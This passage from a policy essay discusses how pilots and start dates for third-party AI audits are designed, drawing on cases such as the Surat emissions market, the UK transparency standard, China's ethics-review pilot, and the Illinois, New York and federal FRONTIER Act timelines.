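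Detecting deception is the main reason to go beyond level 2, but a company that volunteers for a level 3 pilot has little reason to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest having independent teams try to fool the verification technology. The company could also have a few trusted engineers run a small training job and omit it from the records the auditors see. If the auditors didn't find it, their claim to level 3 would be hard to believe.

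Whether a pilot supports expansion also depends on its level. A level 2 pilot provides little evidence for a level 1 roll-out, even though the cheaper level 1 audit may use the same forms. Apollo Research spent four months inside OpenAI, which is long enough for level 2, but its work covered only a few claims about one company.

### From pilot to wider use

The pollution market in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, is a good example of expansion after a strong result. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan (2025) evaluated it in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, using a randomised experiment on just over 300 plants. About half entered a market in which each plant needed permits for the particles it emitted and could trade them with other plants. The rest stayed under the existing limits. Plants in both groups had equipment that measured their emissions continuously,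 so the comparison separated the effect of the market from the effect of monitoring.

Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than plants outside it, and they held enough permits 99% of the time. The researchers estimated that the market cut the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by 11%. Gujarat has since started a second market in Ahmedabad. The regulator had monitoring in place before it asked plants to trade and a credible comparison before it moved to another city. An AI audit body could follow a similar order by requiring usable logs from all 40 developers before it extends the audits.

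The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard expanded with weaker results. It asks public bodies to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect people. The first version appeared in November 2021, and several public bodies tried it. In February 2024 the government said central departments would have to use it, but only 33 records were public in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

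The pilot had shown that willing bodies could fill in the form, but it could not show whether busy departments would, and there was no fine for failing to. Nobody had a full list of the tools in use, so the figure of 33 can't be read as a compliance rate. Before making the standard compulsory, the government could have taken two departments, listed all their tools independently and counted how many had a record after six months.

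China is testing a form of internal oversight. In April 2026 ten government departments issued trial rules for ethics reviews of AI projects, covering issues such as fairness and whether people can control a system (Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026)). The draft rules, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies and universities that develop AI to set up or hire an ethics committee. The committees were to protect human life and also make sure that AI did not undermine the Communist Party's social order, so a well-run review could still serve aims that many foreign regulators would reject.

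Riskier projects need a second review by a panel of outside experts. China Electronics News lists three types: systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety is at stake. The panel has 30 days to check the committee's preliminary review. The committee then makes the final decision and normally reviews the project again at least every six months.

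On 9 May the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a pilot of AI ethics reviews. The ministry's notice calls for more than five standards, a database of risk cases, technical tools and new professional institutions, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). These are all outputs, so the ministry could meet every target without learning whether the committees make good decisions. It could find out with little extra work by counting how often the expert panels disagree with a committee's preliminary review.

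The pilot begins in provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports. These provinces probably have more AI specialists than most. Wang and Yang found a similar bias, towards richer places, in China's earlier experiments. If the ministry wants to know whether the reviews will work nationwide, it should add at least one province without a pilot zone.

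### Start dates in law

Several governments have set dates for AI oversight without waiting for a pilot. Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the annual audit begins a year later. Companies that cross the threshold after that get 90 days. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. A first violation can cost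 $1 million, and later ones $3 million.

This leaves almost 18 months between the signature and the first audits. Latham & Watkins advise developers to use the time to find auditors, because few firms will qualify. Traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A developer could also hold a practice audit in 2027, with defects planted for the auditors to find, but the law doesn't require one.

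Illinois also plans to learn after the audits begin. The cited version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require a state agency to publish a report every year from 2029 and allow it to recommend changes to the law. The report must cover safety incidents, but the agency doesn't have to assess the quality of the audits. Developers can also redact trade secrets from the copies they send to the state. The agency might therefore struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

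New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after a similar law in California. Both require safety frameworks and incident reports but no audits. New York requires most incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. This difference probably makes a poor natural experiment, because the two laws use the same thresholds and will mostly cover the same companies, which may send both states the same report.

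Other state proposals would add outside checks. A bill in the New York State Senate would have third parties verify whether developers follow their own frameworks. In California, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state. SB 813, as introduced that year, would create private bodies to certify developers that chose to apply. Registering auditors first makes sense because a state can then see how many there are before it requires anyone to hire one.

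The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require annual audits nationwide. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's third-party audit provisions but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would impose more oversight on larger developers. Frontier model developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need an annual audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier.

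The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a tight timetable. The Commerce Department has 180 days to write the rules. Within a year of enactment, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors to check compliance with them. If a company publishes at the last moment, its auditor will have no record of compliance to examine. Setting the first audit six months after the framework is published would solve this.

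Some parts of the bill do let the department adjust the rules as it learns. It would review its rules on frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years. However, it could only raise the thresholds. That would let it exempt developers that turned out to be harmless, but covering smaller ones that turned out to be dangerous would take another act of Congress.

Fathom (2026), which has long promoted independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't write one testing method into law. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it had approved proved unsafe. This would help with outdated tests but is less useful against rare disasters, because a poor verifier could keep its licence for years before a model it had approved caused serious harm. The government could identify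 poor verifiers sooner by planting defects in their assessments.

The bill would also override state rules on audits of catastrophic risk, including those in Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If Congress passed it in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin. Developers would avoid duplicate audits, but the federal government would lose the chance to learn from a state's early mistakes.

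| Duty | Start | Room to learn before it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord: hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 | Almost none |
| New York: frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | A year of California's similar law |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Sandboxes, which every country must have by 2 August 2027 |
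| Illinois: annual audit | 1 January 2028 | Almost 18 months, but no required trial |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill): annual audit | Within a year of enactment | About six months after the rules are due |

Europe has the most formal arrangements for learning, but a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months to learn from it before the first high-risk duties apply. Germany's simulation with two companies took longer than that. The EU allowed more time for general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission gained the power to fine them, so both sides had that year to find unclear rules.

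The White House accord gives its six signatories hardly any time, but because it is voluntary, they can change the arrangements without waiting for a legislature. The first year would be much more informative if all six auditors published the hours they worked, the records they requested and the requests their clients refused. Otherwise, the terms that the companies' lawyers accept this month could become the standard just because they came first.

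### Endless pilots and early decisions

A pilot can also continue for years because nobody has to end it. Participants may have privileges that other companies don't, and by letting it run, officials avoid both the risk of expanding and the embarrassment of stopping. The American trial of slaughterhouse inspection was still running after 15 years.

The usual excuse for extending a pilot is that it will produce more data. In the invented example, repeating an unchanged pilot for another year after a pass would reduce the expected value from 55 to about 42, because the delay and extra staff time would outweigh the benefit of catching bad designs. After a failure, a repeat would be worth about −14, so stopping would be better. An extension makes sense when the audit body has changed something, such as its method for small developers, and the new test has its own pass mark and end date. Funding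 should end on the same date, so that continuing requires a decision.

Governments can also commit to a policy too early, as happened with the English trial of individual care budgets. Legislators may have good reasons to act before they have the evidence, especially if they expect a serious accident. But officials can then no longer use the pilot to decide whether to have audits, and they should tell the evaluators so. They can still use it to decide how deep the audits should go, who qualifies as an auditor and which developers to audit first. Illinois could do this in 2027 by asking a few developers to hold practice audits and publishing beforehand a list of the rules it is willing to change.
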